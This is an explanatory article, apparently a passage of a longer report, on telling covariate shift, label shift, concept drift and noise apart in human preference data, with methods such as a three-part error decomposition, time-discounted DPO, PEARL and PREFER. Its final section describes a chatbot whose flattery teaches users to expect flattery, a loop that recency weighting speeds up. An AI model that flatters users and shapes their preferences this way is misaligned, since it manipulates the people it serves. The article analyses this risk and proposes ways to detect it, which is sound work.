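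New judgments can rule out an explanation, but they can't prove the remaining one. If approval were 45% for casual prompts and 10% for medical ones, that would also be concept drift, and telling it apart from label shift would take about 300 medical judgments.

A company can prepare for this by keeping a fixed set of reference cases and mixing them into raters' ordinary work. Repeating a case within a session measures noise, as in the kidney study, and repeating it months later can reveal lasting change. If the company has replaced its raters, it should also ask some of the original ones, because new raters may judge differently even if nobody has changed their mind. The surrounding cases should stay similar each time, since they can affect how raters judge.

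### Splitting a rise in errors into three parts

Situations and judgments often change together. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to estimate how much each change adds to a model's errors.

Old and new judgments are comparable only for situations that occur in both sets of data. The method therefore constructs a shared distribution S that gives most weight to situations common in both:

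s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of situation x in the old and new data. If x is missing from either set, its weight is zero.

Let R_old(x) be the model's average error in situation x under the old judgments, and R_new(x) its average error under the new ones. The method gets from the old error to the new one in three steps.

1. Keep the old judgments, but move from the old mix of situations to the shared mix. The error rises if the shared situations were always harder for the model.
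2. Keep the shared mix, but replace the old judgments with the new ones. Any change in error comes from different judgments of the same situations.
3. Keep the new judgments, but move from the shared mix to the new mix. The error rises if the model does badly in situations that were rare or absent in training.

In symbols, with E for an average over the mix in its subscript,

E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old] = (E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_S[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new]).

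If a model predicts that people will approve of every blunt answer, its error rate is the share they reject, which rises from 38% to 62%. The table breaks down this 24-point increase under each explanation.

| Explanation | Harder familiar cases | Changed judgments | Rare or new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Label shift | 1.2 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| Concept drift | 0 | 24 | 0 |

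Under covariate shift, for example, casual prompts make up 80% of the old mix and 20% of the new one, so they make up half of the shared mix. The error rises from 38% on the old mix to 50% on the shared mix, stays at 50% when the new judgments replace the old ones, and rises to 62% on the new mix. Label shift counts almost entirely as changed judgments, so the company would still need the medical prompts to identify label shift.

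The method needs judgments from both periods, but only enough new ones to estimate an average error, not to train a new model. To estimate the shared mix, it trains a second model to classify cases as old or new, and gives the most weight to cases that model can't classify confidently.

Cai and colleagues tested the method by using US census data to predict whether people had jobs. They chose or constructed the shifts, so they could check whether the largest part suggested a remedy that worked.

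| Training data | Data in use | Largest part of the loss | Remedy | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | Changed relationship | Add education | 61%, 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | Rare or new cases | Collect data on older people | 66%, 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | Harder familiar cases | Reweight the old data | 69%, 80% |

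The Maryland case shows why the middle part is an unreliable measure of changed values. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, but the model had no data on education, so the missing context looked like a changed relationship. The middle part can also be zero when judgments have changed, if casual users become stricter and medical users more lenient by amounts that cancel out. If people change their minds about situations that were rare in the old data, most of the effect appears in the third part.

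The method also helped explain a failure in classifying satellite images. Cai and colleagues examined a technique that, like Wu and Choudhury's DIAL, trains a network to represent old and new cases similarly. The technique reduced the loss from unfamiliar representations but increased the loss from a changed relationship between representations and labels, and overall it did no better than ordinary training. This would happen if the network matched the wrong cases with each other.

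### Applying the split to human preferences

Nobody appears to have published this decomposition for the human comparisons used to train reward models. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses it for models that make predictions from tables. For preferences, x would be a prompt with two responses, and the error could be the share of pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

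The main obstacle is limited overlap between the datasets. Responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data are so much shorter than those in HelpSteer3 that a model could probably identify which dataset most pairs came from by length alone, and the shared mix would depend on a few unusual pairs. Le and colleagues acknowledged that such datasets also differ in their labelling policies. A developer could separate the effects of situations and judges by asking each dataset's judges to label a random sample of the other's pairs. If both groups judged the same pairs alike, the reward model's failure to transfer would come from the situations.

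Most public datasets also can't be used to follow the same people over time. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) compared five public datasets and found that only two, PRISM and OpenAssistant, keep persistent user identifiers.

The closest application is to consumers simulated by language models. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) distinguish panels with the wrong mix of customers from panels that misrepresent how those customers would answer. If a panel includes too many young urban shoppers, a company can give them less weight. But reweighting doesn't correct a panel that exaggerates how eager those shoppers are to buy, so the company needs answers from real people.

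Their simulations also include a problem that neither remedy fixes. When people's decision to respond depended on what their answer would have been, 95% confidence intervals contained the truth at most 0.2% of the time.

Voluntary chatbot ratings could easily have this problem. Suppose 70% of users like an answer, but only 5% of them click a rating button, compared with 20% of those who dislike it. Recorded approval will be 37%. If both groups had previously clicked equally often, approval would seem to have fallen from 70% to 37%, even though neither the situations nor the judgments had changed. The company could check by surveying a random sample of users and following up with those who don't reply.

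### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each cause calls for a different remedy, and each remedy has its own requirements.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of familiar situations | People judge the reference cases as before | Reweight old judgments | Overlap between old and new situations |
| Unfamiliar situations | Few old cases resemble the new ones | Collect judgments of the new cases | People can form a considered view |
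| Hidden context | Judgments are steady within each group of users | Record the context | Every group judges each kind of case |
| Noise | Repeated answers differ as much after a minute as after a year | Average more judgments | No lasting change during that time |
| Lasting change in judgments | Disagreement grows with time | Collect new judgments and give recent ones more weight | Dated judgments, and enough recent ones |

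Reweighting does not correct for concept drift. If the mix is still 80% casual and 20% medical, every weight is 1, so the company keeps predicting 62% approval when the true figure is 38%. It also keeps giving casual users blunt answers, which 60% of them now reject.

Mistaking noise for drift also leads to bad decisions. Suppose the share of people who approve of an answer stays at 70%, and a company collects 10 judgments a week. In about 15% of weeks, 5 or fewer of the 10 people will approve. A company that follows the latest week and gives the answer only if most people approve would withdraw it about eight times a year, even though approval hadn't changed. If it averaged the whole year's 520 judgments, the standard error would be only 2 percentage points.

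Averaging fails when the change is real. If approval was 70% for six months and then 40% for six months, the yearly average is 55%, and the company keeps giving an answer that most people now reject. The right amount of averaging depends on how fast people change, which the reference cases can measure.

### Giving recent judgments more weight

A compromise is to use all the judgments but let their influence fade with age. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO) in this way. They multiply the loss for a comparison made at time t by

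γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison 14 steps older than the newest ones counts about half as much as they do. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

The guarantee allows preferences to change at any moment, but it requires a known upper limit on the total change, enough variety in the responses, and some comparisons from every time step. If the limit on total change stays fixed, the guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Standard methods need only 4 times as many when preferences don't change.

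Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They simulated drift by labelling earlier comparisons with one reward model and later ones with another. When most labels changed and the change came late, their method predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary methods. In another test, answers to questions about global issues gradually shifted from those of people in the US to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The method's accuracy stayed above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped.

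When preferences didn't change, the method matched ordinary DPO, but discounting reduces how much the model can learn from the same data. With γ at 0.95 and 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps, the weighted data are only as informative as about 3,900 ordinary comparisons. Ordinary DPO probably had more data than it needed in that test, and discounting could hurt performance more with a smaller dataset. In the tests that switched suddenly from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues also chose γ so that comparisons from before the change got less than 1% of the newest ones' weight. They used the date of the change to do this, which a company usually doesn't know.

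Discounting all judgments by age also discards those that are still valid. Someone who now wants longer answers may care about accuracy as much as ever. The PEARL method therefore raises its uncertainty only for the features involved in a surprising error. It also shows a user more varied responses when its predictions for that user have been poor. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that no fixed amount of this exploration is best for both stable and changing users, because it is needed to learn about changing preferences but wasted when preferences are stable.

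A test of PEARL used ratings by 1,500 people in PRISM, with the ratings of half the users reversed. The responses PEARL chose had an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that kept learning but always chose the response it rated highest reached 0.601, the best method that used only a window of recent data reached 0.560, and random choice reached 0.542. Without any reversal, PEARL reached 0.681, almost as good as the 0.684 from always choosing the top-rated response. But because the test reversed each affected user's whole scale, it doesn't show that PEARL can relearn someone's taste for length while keeping what it knows about their taste for accuracy, which is the case that motivated the method.

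### How a system can miss a change

A system that shows people only what they used to like may never learn what they like now. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, found signs of this in a system that writes personalised summaries of product reviews. The system keeps a weight for each of ten topics and updates it after the user rates a summary:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(ηfz).

Here z is the topic's share of the summary, f is how far the rating exceeds the user's recent average, and η is the learning rate. A rating above that average raises the weights of the topics in the summary, and one below it lowers them.

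The researchers simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from one topic to another. They compared a version that always picked the highest-scoring review sentences for the summary with one that picked sentences partly at random. Both lagged behind the change, but the partly random version recovered better. If the summary covers only the old topic, a poor rating shows that the user has lost interest in it, but not which topic replaced it. Random selection sometimes includes the new topic and gets a good rating for it.

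Roy and colleagues also prove a limit on the system's cumulative loss that grows with the total change in preferences, but they note that this limit doesn't guarantee that the system will recover the true preferences. They also had 61 people compare summaries, who preferred the personalised one 69.9% of the time. But each person was given a scenario to judge from, so this study didn't test whether the system can follow someone whose preferences change.

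All three methods therefore rely on simulated drift. The simulations show that the methods can follow a change whose form the researchers chose, but not how often real preferences change that way.

### When the system caused the change

A method that follows recent judgments also follows changes the system itself caused. In the earlier flattery example, approval of a critical answer fell from 62% to 38% because the chatbot had taught more users to expect flattery. A company that relied on the old judgments would keep giving critical answers, since most people approved of them, but one that relied on recent judgments would stop. More users would then come to expect flattery, and approval of critical answers would fall further towards 30%. Giving recent judgments more weight speeds up this loop.

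Reference cases would reveal the change but not its cause. To find the cause, the company could randomly assign some users to a version that doesn't flatter, and later show both groups the same critical answers. If approval is 62% in the group without flattery and 38% in the other, flattery is the likely cause. By the same standard as before, about 33 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If approval is 38% in both groups, the cause is probably something else, although the effect can also spread between groups when users talk to each other.

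The company would still have to decide whether the change was legitimate, and it can't settle that with the weights in a training formula. Son and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats present preferences as the most important. If the company decides not to follow the change, it can use the judgments of users who never encountered the flattering version as recent data that the flattery has not directly shaped.
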